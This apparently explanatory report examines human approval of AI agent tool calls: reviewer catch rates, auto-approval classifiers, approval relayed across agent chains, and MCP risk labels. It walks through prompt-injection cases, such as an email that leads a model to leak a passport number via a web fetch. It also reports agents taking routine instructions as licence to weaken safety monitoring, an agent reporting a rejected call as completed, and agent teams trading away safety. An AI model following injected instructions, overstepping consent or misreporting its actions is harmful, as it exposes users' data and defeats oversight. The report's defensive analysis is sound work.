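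The testers refused that command 143 times (13.6%). A classifier, a model that reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so having them check the commands it allowed would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

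Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had little to lose because they were working on a stranger's code. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, the 13.6% catch rate is close to the 17% of phone users who looked at permissions before installing an app. At that catch rate, and with the invented costs used earlier, a prompt would be justified only if more than about one call in 1,360 were harmful.

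### Where "one in three" comes from

Blogs repeat a more favorable figure. Ganglani (2026), in *HITL Approval Patterns for AI Agent Tool Calls*, writes that people answering yes-or-no prompts miss about a third of risky commands, and attributes this to a study of 40,000 runs. ("HITL" stands for "human in the loop".) The source is scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which analyzes 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock.

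The post derives "one in three" from a mean accuracy of 66.3%. Accuracy normally counts safe commands that a player wrongly blocked as well as threats the player missed, so the two aren't interchangeable. The miss rates for each type of threat suggest an overall rate somewhat below a third:

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
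| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown service | 33.4% |
| Reading what the task doesn't need | Opening a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players also refused many safe commands, including 45% of routine requests to clear out a project's old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

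Players most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Here the script sent data to an outside address. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players approved the command.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. In Anthropic's study, the testers had no warning and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two results, although the tasks also differed. Anthropic's setup is closer to everyday work, where dangerous commands are rare, so "one in three" is probably an optimistic estimate of how well people review commands.

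### How much the design of a prompt matters

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better approval prompt improves decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

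The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval prompts. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

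| Prompt | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| With linked steps and combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each version.

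A user would rarely see this many unsafe requests. If only ten calls in 10,000 were harmful and people behaved exactly as they did in the study, then with the short description they would stop four or five of the ten, refuse about 830 harmless calls and spend about 45 hours on the task. With the linked version, they would stop seven or eight, refuse about 1,400 harmless calls and spend about 92 hours. Either way, they would refuse about 185 harmless calls for each harmful one they stopped, and the earlier formula for prompting leaves out these refusals. Real users would probably refuse fewer calls of both kinds once they learned that almost every request was harmless.

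Most products still use prompts similar to the plainer ones. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical production prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

### Confidence without detection

In two other experiments, people supervised agents without a prompt for each action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

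Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect. More experienced Python programmers did better, but people who used agents more often did not.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, though only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that occasional failures won't keep reviewers alert for long.

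Attacks through the agent are even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Some security warnings increased trust in the agent, apparently because they made it look transparent. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to check.

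In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight website tasks on their own and eight while overseeing an agent. Letting the playback continue counted as approval. According to Hossain and colleagues, research on this kind of oversight shows that it helps people avoid manipulative pages but also narrows their attention and adds mental effort.

### What an approval rate can show

The widely reported 93% approval rate comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Anthropic doesn't state the period or the number of prompts behind either figure, so the difference may not be a real increase.

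Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it also says that most requests are probably safe. The rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Here are two invented users who each see 10,000 prompts:

| | Careful user, little harm | Careless user, more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 200 |
| Harmful requests refused | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 290 | 280 |
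| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The careful user stops every harmful call, while the careless one lets 180 through. People also refuse calls for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change of mind. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more closely, or they may just disagree with them more often. The experiment with the 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless review.

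Records of automatic approval are easier to interpret, because nobody reviews a call that runs without a prompt. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost anything in practice, for example by covering every Python script.

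Experience seems to increase the use of automatic approval. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Part of the rise may come from people changing default settings they never liked, according to Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may be replacing advance approval with supervision, which works only for harm they can notice in time.

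In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to produce careful approval. The sample wasn't representative, and people may underreport their carelessness.

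*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved an uninformative prompt, and some involved both. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, doesn't show what the script will do. Since the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

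Anthropic also compared harm between modes, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. People chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the gap doesn't show that the classifier prevented harm.

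### Seven hosts in November 2025

Hosts differ in what they offer besides a yes-or-no approval prompt. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven hosts, using versions from November 2025. The confirmation column comes from the researchers' review of existing reports, and the sandbox column comes from documents rather than tests. "Possible" means that a sandbox was limited to paid enterprise versions or that the researchers hadn't verified it.

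| Host | Warned of risks | Asked for confirmation | Sandbox | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Yes | For most dangerous steps | Unknown | Partial |
| Claude Code | Partly | Showed commands before running them | Possible | Unknown |
| Cursor | No | For terminal commands, by default | Possible | No |
| Cline | Yes | Depended on the user's settings | No | Yes |
| Continue | Partly | Depended on the user's settings | No | Partial |
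| Gemini CLI | Partly | For commands | Possible | Unknown |
| Langflow | Partly | None described | No | No |

Cursor asked users to approve terminal commands but gave them no information about the risk, so its prompts were confirmations rather than warnings. Some entries are now out of date. Anthropic described a built-in sandbox for Claude Code in March 2026, and both Claude Code and Cursor have since made automatic review the default for many users.

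### Alternatives to asking about every call

**Sandboxes.** A host can let a tool run without asking if the tool can't reach anything valuable. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues) proposes combining automated code analysis with sandboxes that check a tool's actions as it runs, so the host doesn't have to trust the tool's documentation. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a tool that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A badly configured sandbox may also give false reassurance. Neither source gives a figure for how much harm sandboxes prevent in ordinary use, so the argument for them is based mainly on how they work.

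**Batched approval.** Users can approve a whole plan at once, or check the work at a few points along the way. This interrupts them less often, and the 39% rejection rate for plans shows that they don't approve everything automatically. But a user who approves a plan hasn't seen the exact arguments of later calls, and the agent may read an injected instruction after the approval. If users check only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In an image-editing task from *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agent selects the wrong area of a picture and then can't remove the intended object.

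**Previews.** The linked history in the study by Hossain and colleagues is a kind of preview, since it shows what an action will do before it happens. It had the best catch rate of the four prompts but took twice as long to read as the short description. It also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test without participants, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would not have seen about one in nine. When the researchers used the software to block actions instead of informing reviewers, the share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

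**Automated classifiers.** *Magentic-UI* (2025) uses a classifier to decide when to ask a person for approval. It asks about actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email, and about uncertain cases. Claude Code's auto mode can block an action without asking first. The agent then looks for a safer approach, and the user gets a prompt only if the agent needs permission or keeps getting blocked.

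Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' results, which could contain injected instructions. In tests that Anthropic reported in March, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

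In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Agents can make the same mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

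Outside testers have also tried to get past these classifiers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each model it tested. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permissions bypassed, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the classifier. The classifier's effect is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

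In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. They compare the 7% figure with the roughly 40% of actions that were previously blocked for some corporate customers. This suggests far fewer interruptions, though the first figure is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the classifier misses.

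Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although people in one experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. None of these experiments tested reviewers who know the system and have a reason to read carefully, such as an engineer who gets one prompt about a database they run.

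## Approval across chains of agents

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, so the program that needs approval may have no direct connection to the person who can give it. Suppose a user tells a software travel agent, "Book me a refundable flight to Lisbon on Tuesday, for up to $400." The travel agent delegates the booking to another company's agent, which finds a flight and calls a payment tool to charge the user's card.

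The user may not be able to settle every permission in that first sentence. The IETF draft *Authorization use cases* (2026) discusses a similar request to plan a business trip. According to the draft, nobody may know at the start exactly which permissions a task needs, because they emerge as the agent plans and acts.

### How a question reaches the user

Any agent or tool in the chain may need input from the user. The travel agent may not know which airport the user prefers, the booking agent may find that the only refundable fare costs $412, and the payment tool may need approval for the charge. Only the travel agent is in contact with the user, through the app where they typed the request, so a question from the payment tool has to pass through both agents, and so does the user's answer.

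Suppose the booking agent picks a cheaper fare, and each link shortens the question it receives:

| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| Payment tool to booking agent | Charge $389.00 to the card ending 4242; payee Example Air; non-refundable fare; no checked bag |
| Booking agent to travel agent | "Confirm the $389 basic fare with Example Air?" |
| Travel agent to user | "I found a flight for $389. Shall I book it?" |

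All three messages are accurate, but a user who asked for a refundable ticket will probably approve the last one. The payment tool then receives an approval that seems to cover terms the user never saw. An agent can also leave out the user's conditions when it passes a request to another agent. If the travel agent asks only for "a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday, maximum $400", the booking agent has no reason to avoid a non-refundable fare.

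A bank can sometimes check with the user directly instead of going through the chain of agents. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the card issuer or another party to challenge a payment through existing checks such as 3DS2, which the user can answer in a banking app. But the bank knows only the amount and the payee, so it can't tell that the user wanted a refund.

### Paused tasks in Agent2Agent

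Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents from different developers. An early version, 0.2.1, already aimed to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This protects each company's data, but a booking agent that receives a request from another agent, for example, can't look up what the user originally typed.

In A2A, a task that one agent gives another is always in one of nine states, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Two of these states pause the work. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "input required" as meaning that the task needs more input from the user, and "auth required" as meaning that it needs authentication. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that develops identity software for agents, interprets "auth required" more broadly to include any step that exceeds the agent's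 authority, such as a destructive action that needs a person's approval. By that reading, an agent booking a flight would use "input required" to ask about airports and "auth required" to get approval for the charge.

1. The payment tool needs approval for the charge, and the booking agent has no authority to give it.
2. The booking agent sets its task to "auth required" and attaches a message in ordinary language.
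3. The travel agent now has to obtain the authorization. If it is itself working on a task for the user's app, it can set that task to "auth required" too.
4. The app asks the user, and the answer goes back down the chain.

A2A standardizes how a task pauses for permission, but not the permission itself. A working draft of the specification, quoted by AGNTCY, leaves the permission's scope, form, duration and revocation to each agent's developers, the credential's issuer, or an extension. Under the draft, agents must not treat the task's change of state as authorization for any particular operation, or assume that a credential obtained through this process covers later messages in the task.

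A2A messages also have no field that names the operation. The booking agent has to work out from the text whether the travel agent's request is to book, change or cancel a flight, so an automatic rule such as "never cancel without asking" has nothing definite to check. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the caller's permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain permissions by claiming to have them.

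### Permission requests in the Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol, which usually connects an agent to a code editor, covers only the first link in the travel example. The protocol's *Tool Calls* lets an agent ask for permission before it runs a tool, and the user can allow or reject the operation once or always. The agent, not the editor, stores an "always" decision and determines what it covers and how long it lasts.

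In the second version of Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, an approval request needs only a title and at least one option. The agent can add the exact command or the tool call's details, but it can also just ask "Continue with the booking?" A draft of version 2 has been available since July 2026, according to Agent Client Protocol's *Updates*, but it is still in preview and may change.

Elicitation in the Agent Client Protocol closely follows MCP's forms and links. An agent that forwards questions from an MCP server must tell the server which kinds of question the editor can display. It must also tie each question to the connection that receives it and, where there is a login, to the verified user. An editor that can't display a form should return an error rather than "decline" or "cancel", because those report a choice by the user and would pass a technical fault down the chain as a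 refusal.

The user's answer goes back to the travel agent that asked. It contains no signature that the booking agent or the payment tool could check, so they have to rely on the travel agent's report of what the user said.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives later links something to check. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. If the user is present, AP2's *Flow Examples* describes roughly these steps:

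1. The airline signs a checkout that lists the ticket and its price.
2. The shopping agent passes the checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the purchase and confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs a checkout mandate for the airline and a payment mandate for the company that supplies the card credentials.
4. That company verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
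5. The airline compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it created and starts the payment. The payment processor then checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits the trusted surface from using a language model and requires verification to run in ordinary, predictable code. Both mandates contain a hash of the airline's checkout. An intermediate agent can still summarize the purchase badly in conversation, but if it changed the checkout before the user signed, the hash would not match and the airline would refuse the sale. The user can therefore see the fare terms as the airline wrote them, if the checkout includes them.

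If the user won't be present, they sign "open" mandates that set limits. For the flight, the payment half might look like this, with the key shortened:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 40000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "air-7", "name": "Example Air" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
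      "conditional_transaction_id": "Qw8r...5kLs" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1796493600
}
```

The amount is in cents, and the reference links the mandate to the matching checkout mandate. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase, and the companies that receive it check whether the purchase is within the limits.

AP2's documentation defines limits on merchants, items, amounts, payment methods and dates, but no limit on whether a ticket is refundable. To require a refundable ticket, the user could list acceptable tickets by identifier, or developers could define a new kind of limit that the airline's software would also have to support.

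In one variant, the company behind the agent signs the mandate with its own key instead of having the user sign it, so the mandate shows only that the company vouches for the user's approval.

| Mechanism | What the person sees | Record of the answer | What a later link can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A paused task | The app's version of a free-text message | The task's state and messages | Nothing about the approval, unless developers add it |
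| Agent Client Protocol permission request | A title and options, perhaps with the exact command | The chosen option; the agent stores "always" decisions | Nothing |
| Agent Client Protocol elicitation | A form, or a link with its full address | "Accept", "decline" or "cancel", with any form contents | Nothing, though a linked website can keep its own record |
| AP2, user present | The exact purchase and payment | Signed mandates and receipts | The signature, the items and the amount |
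| AP2, user absent | The limits | Signed limits, the agent's signed purchase and receipts | Whether the purchase fits the limits |

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need to know what the user authorized and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Only AP2's records are designed to answer both questions. (Who is legally responsible is a separate matter.)

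### An agent that answers for the user

The booking agent's job is to complete bookings, so its model might answer "yes" when the payment tool requests approval. As with MCP's elicitation, the tool couldn't detect that no person had answered.

Developers sometimes build in automatic approval deliberately. Rivet's *Approvals* documents agentOS, a system that runs agents and answers their Agent Client Protocol permission requests according to a policy. The default policy is "allow all", so a developer who wants a person to decide has to choose "ask", which also records the exact request. The protocol permits automatic answers that follow the user's settings, but a default that the user has never seen hardly counts as the user's setting.

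An agent can also fail to send a permission request at all. In *ACP*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes how Cursor's command-line agent rejected a tool call internally without sending a request, then reported the call as "completed". The user's application had no chance to show a dialog. The same fault would be more dangerous in an agent that allowed the call instead of rejecting it.

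AP2 prevents this kind of substitution only if the payment companies require a mandate. The booking agent can't produce the user's signature, and an open mandate can be used only with the key of the agent it names.

### An approval that covers too much

Suppose the user approves a $389 fare, but it sells out before the booking agent can pay. The agent might treat the approval as permission to book any flight under $400, or to add a $45 seat. It might also apply a saved "always allow payments" setting to a hotel booking.

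Under the Agent Client Protocol, agents SHOULD perform only the operation that the user approved, ask again if the command or its target changes, and state the scope of a remembered decision in the option's name. However, these are recommendations that the agent applies itself, and it benefits from a broad interpretation. The editor can't enforce them once the agent has received an answer to its permission request.

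With a closed AP2 mandate, the airline would reject a different flight because the hash wouldn't match. An open mandate is easier to misuse because any purchase within its limits is valid. An agent could also try to use it twice. To stop an agent from approving several checkouts, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so this rule is weak protection unless the companies that verify mandates keep track of earlier ones. The card company is probably in the best position to do that, because one airline can't see what the agent bought from another.

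### When every link assumes another has checked

The payment tool may rely on the booking agent to have checked the fare terms. The booking agent may rely on the travel agent to have shown them to the user, and the travel agent may rely on an earlier step to have filtered out anything unsuitable. Each assumption is reasonable, but when all three are made, nobody checks the fare terms.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem, diffusion of responsibility, in teams of agents that build software. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The comparison covered five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

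In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients. Since treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, the average would be at least $1,445 per patient.

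Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to its gap on the other.

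Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to notice harm and less likely to fix it when they did. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the average gap in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't control the behaviors directly. In the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

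The findings on attempted remedies are the most relevant to chains of approval. It didn't reliably help to have agents review each other's work, tell every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or require them to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points.

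Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test relayed approvals, and no person took part in the teams' decisions. The agents were all cooperative and all ran on Claude models. But the failure of mutual review suggests that adding another link to check bookings may do little good unless one link is clearly responsible for stopping bad bookings.

Adding checks to a chain of agents can let more errors through if each link relies on the others to catch them. Suppose one careful link catches 50% of bad bookings. Three equally careful links that check independently would miss only 12.5%. But if each link checks less carefully because the other two are also checking, and catches only 10%, the chain would miss about 73%, compared with 50% for one careful link.

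### Where to ask

When the user is asked at the first link, they set limits before the work starts, such as a $400 maximum, a Tuesday date and a refundable booking. They answer once and can then leave. These limits help only if something later in the chain enforces them, because the booking agent might never be told that the booking must be refundable. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting limits for a group of agents, and for each member, into the access tokens they use. This could keep the booking agent within its share of the task, but a token is better at expressing a specific limit, such as a $400 maximum charge, than a broad requirement, such as suiting the user's plans.

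Asking the user for approval at the last link in the chain avoids relying on the summaries. AGNTCY's software can hold a tool call and send a notification to the user's phone, showing which agent is calling, what it is calling and which tool it wants to use. The user sees the request shortly before it runs, but they may not recognize the booking agent and have only a short time to respond. The notification also needs more context, since people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused more unsafe actions when they could see the original instructions and the earlier steps. AGNTCY also argues that the approver needs both the original objective and the specific action. However, software further down the chain can't test a call against an objective written in ordinary prose.

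A signed approval that travels with the request lets the payment company check the user's decision without trusting either agent. It takes more work to build, since every company involved needs compatible software and keys. It also doesn't make users read more carefully, and a mandate to buy a non-refundable ticket is valid even if the user signed it without looking.

For the Lisbon flight, it seems best for the user to sign limits at the start and for the agents to work within them. Anything outside the limits would go to the user as a direct question, with the airline's own details. AP2 already supports much of this. If a purchase doesn't fit the limits, the merchant or the card company can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. With a $412 fare, the user would then get a new question, and no agent would have to guess whether the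 extra $12 matters.

AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the user's mandate names the travel agent's key, the booking agent can't complete the purchase and has to return the checkout to the travel agent for signing. This is slower, but it means the agent that received the user's original request makes the decision. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, is now using AP2 as a starting point for standards on purchases by agents.

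## Proposals for richer risk and data labels

Most tool calls have nothing as definite to check as a purchase's amount and payee, which a payment company can compare with a signed limit. Harm also often comes from several calls that would each be acceptable alone, but MCP's hints describe one tool at a time. Contributors have therefore proposed labels that would let a host track what data a session has read and where the session could send it.

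### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out.

Suppose a user types "Find my hotel booking and check whether they serve breakfast before seven." The host is connected to a mail server that offers `search_mail` and a web server that offers `fetch_page`, which retrieves the page at any address it is given.

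1. The model searches the mailbox for "hotel". The results include the booking, which contains a passport number, and a stranger's message with "hotel" in the subject line.
2. The stranger's message tells AI assistants to confirm the booking by opening a certain web address with the guest's passport number added to the end.
3. The model calls `fetch_page` with that address.
4. The attacker's website records the address, including the passport number.

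Both tools can truthfully have `readOnlyHint: true`, because neither changes anything. A host that asks for approval only before writes would run both calls without asking. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image.

Companies usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the route through which the data left. But MCP users mix tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can close every route. Willison concludes that these users can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of private data, strangers' text and a route for data to leave. This is sound advice, but it rules out a lot of useful work, since a mailbox supplies both private data and strangers' text.

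Data can also leak without an attacker. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MCPHunt, a benchmark for cases in which an agent spreads a password or key from one MCP server to another while doing what the user asked. For example, an agent might copy a configuration file that contains a password into a support ticket. A host that checks only for untrusted text would miss this leak.

The existing hints are a poor guide to any of this. *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026) describes how MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers, can use them to look for the trifecta. It treats a tool that isn't read-only as a sign of access to private data, and an open-world tool that writes as a sign that data can be sent out. By those rules, neither `search_mail` nor `fetch_page` would count, and the hotel session would look safe.

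### Labels for tools, results and planned calls

In February 2025, before MCP had annotations, bilby91 (2025), in *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool*, suggested labeling tools as sensitive if they need heightened security, after first considering a flag that only required confirmation. By March 2026, contributors had five SEPs open, and participants in a separate discussion had suggested three more hints. The table also includes SEP-1862, a related proposal to refine the existing hints. A SEP has the status "proposal" until someone sponsors it, and then becomes a "draft".

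| Proposal | What it labels | New fields | What a host could do | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, trust and sensitivity | Results, single items within them, and requests | `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint`, `openWorldHint`, `maliciousActivityHint`, `attribution` | Restrict later calls according to what the session has read | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-1984, governance and interface | Tools | A comprehensive set | Apply company rules, explain tools to users | Draft, April 2026 |
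| SEP-1561 | Tools | `unsafeOutputHint` | Treat the output as a possible injection | Proposal, March 2026 |
| SEP-1560 | Tools | `secretHint` | Keep the output away from tools that send data out | Proposal, March 2026 |
| SEP-1487 | Tools | `trustedHint` | Relax its checks | Proposal, March 2026 |
| Discussion 2382 | Tools | `sensitiveHint`, `egressHint`, `reversibleHint` | Spot risky combinations, warn about permanent actions | Discussion, March 2026 |
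| SEP-1862, tool resolution | A planned call | None; it refines existing hints | Skip the prompt if this particular call is harmless | Draft, April 2026 |

For SEP-1561, SEP-1560 and SEP-1487, the host's response is inferred from the names of the hints.

The three hints from the discussion would fill gaps in the current set. According to Dumbris, `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that handle credentials, personal details or financial records. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, which `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish from tools that bring in outside text. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently, and could also mark sending an email as irreversible.

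With these hints, a host could detect before the first call that the hotel session combines access to a mailbox with a way to send data out. But it would detect the same combination in almost every session that has both mail and web access, including harmless ones, because a tool's label has to cover everything the tool might return, from a newsletter to a passport number.

SEP-1913 labels the returned data instead. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI based it on gaps their companies found when running MCP in production. According to gyorgy, the proposal's `sensitiveHint` describes a result and can be low, medium or high. Each item in a list of search results can have its own label.

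The labels then accumulate over the session. As Dumbris describes the rules, sensitivity can rise but never fall, a yes-or-no label stays true once any result has set it, and the list of sources keeps growing. In the hotel session, the labels might develop like this:

| Step | Labels on the new data | Labels on the session |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Low, not private | Low, not private |
| `search_mail` returns the booking and the stranger's message | High, private, open-world | High, private, open-world |
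| `fetch_page` returns a public page, if the host allows the call | Low, not private, open-world | High, private, open-world |

In an example from gyorgy, a host could have a rule against sending private data to open-world tools. The rule would stop the model from opening the attacker's address, but it would also block the hotel's own website, because the private label covers the whole session, whatever the address. If the host asked for approval instead, the user would face a prompt for every web page until the session ended. Nearly all long sessions would end up with the strictest labels, and users would routinely approve the prompts without reading them.

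SEP-1862 addresses a different problem, that a hint describes the tool and not the call. Morrow (2025), in *SEP-1862*, gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can read or delete. Its developer has to label it destructive, so the user gets prompts even for reading. Under the proposal, the host would first send the server the intended arguments:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
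    "name": "manage_files",
    "arguments": { "action": "read" }
  }
}
```

The server would return the tool's definition with hints for that call, here `readOnlyHint: true`. The original labels would still describe the worst case, and a host that wasn't going to prompt the user anyway could skip the step. Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the idea but asked what a host should do if the returned definition described different arguments from the ones the host had just sent.

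The exchange also creates a privacy problem. If the host asks the server about a call first, the server receives the arguments before the user sees a prompt. This hardly matters for `manage_files`, but if the argument is the text of a private contract, refusing the call would be too late to keep it from the server. Hosts would need to limit this step to servers they trust with the data, or to arguments that contain nothing private.

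### Five questions for a new annotation

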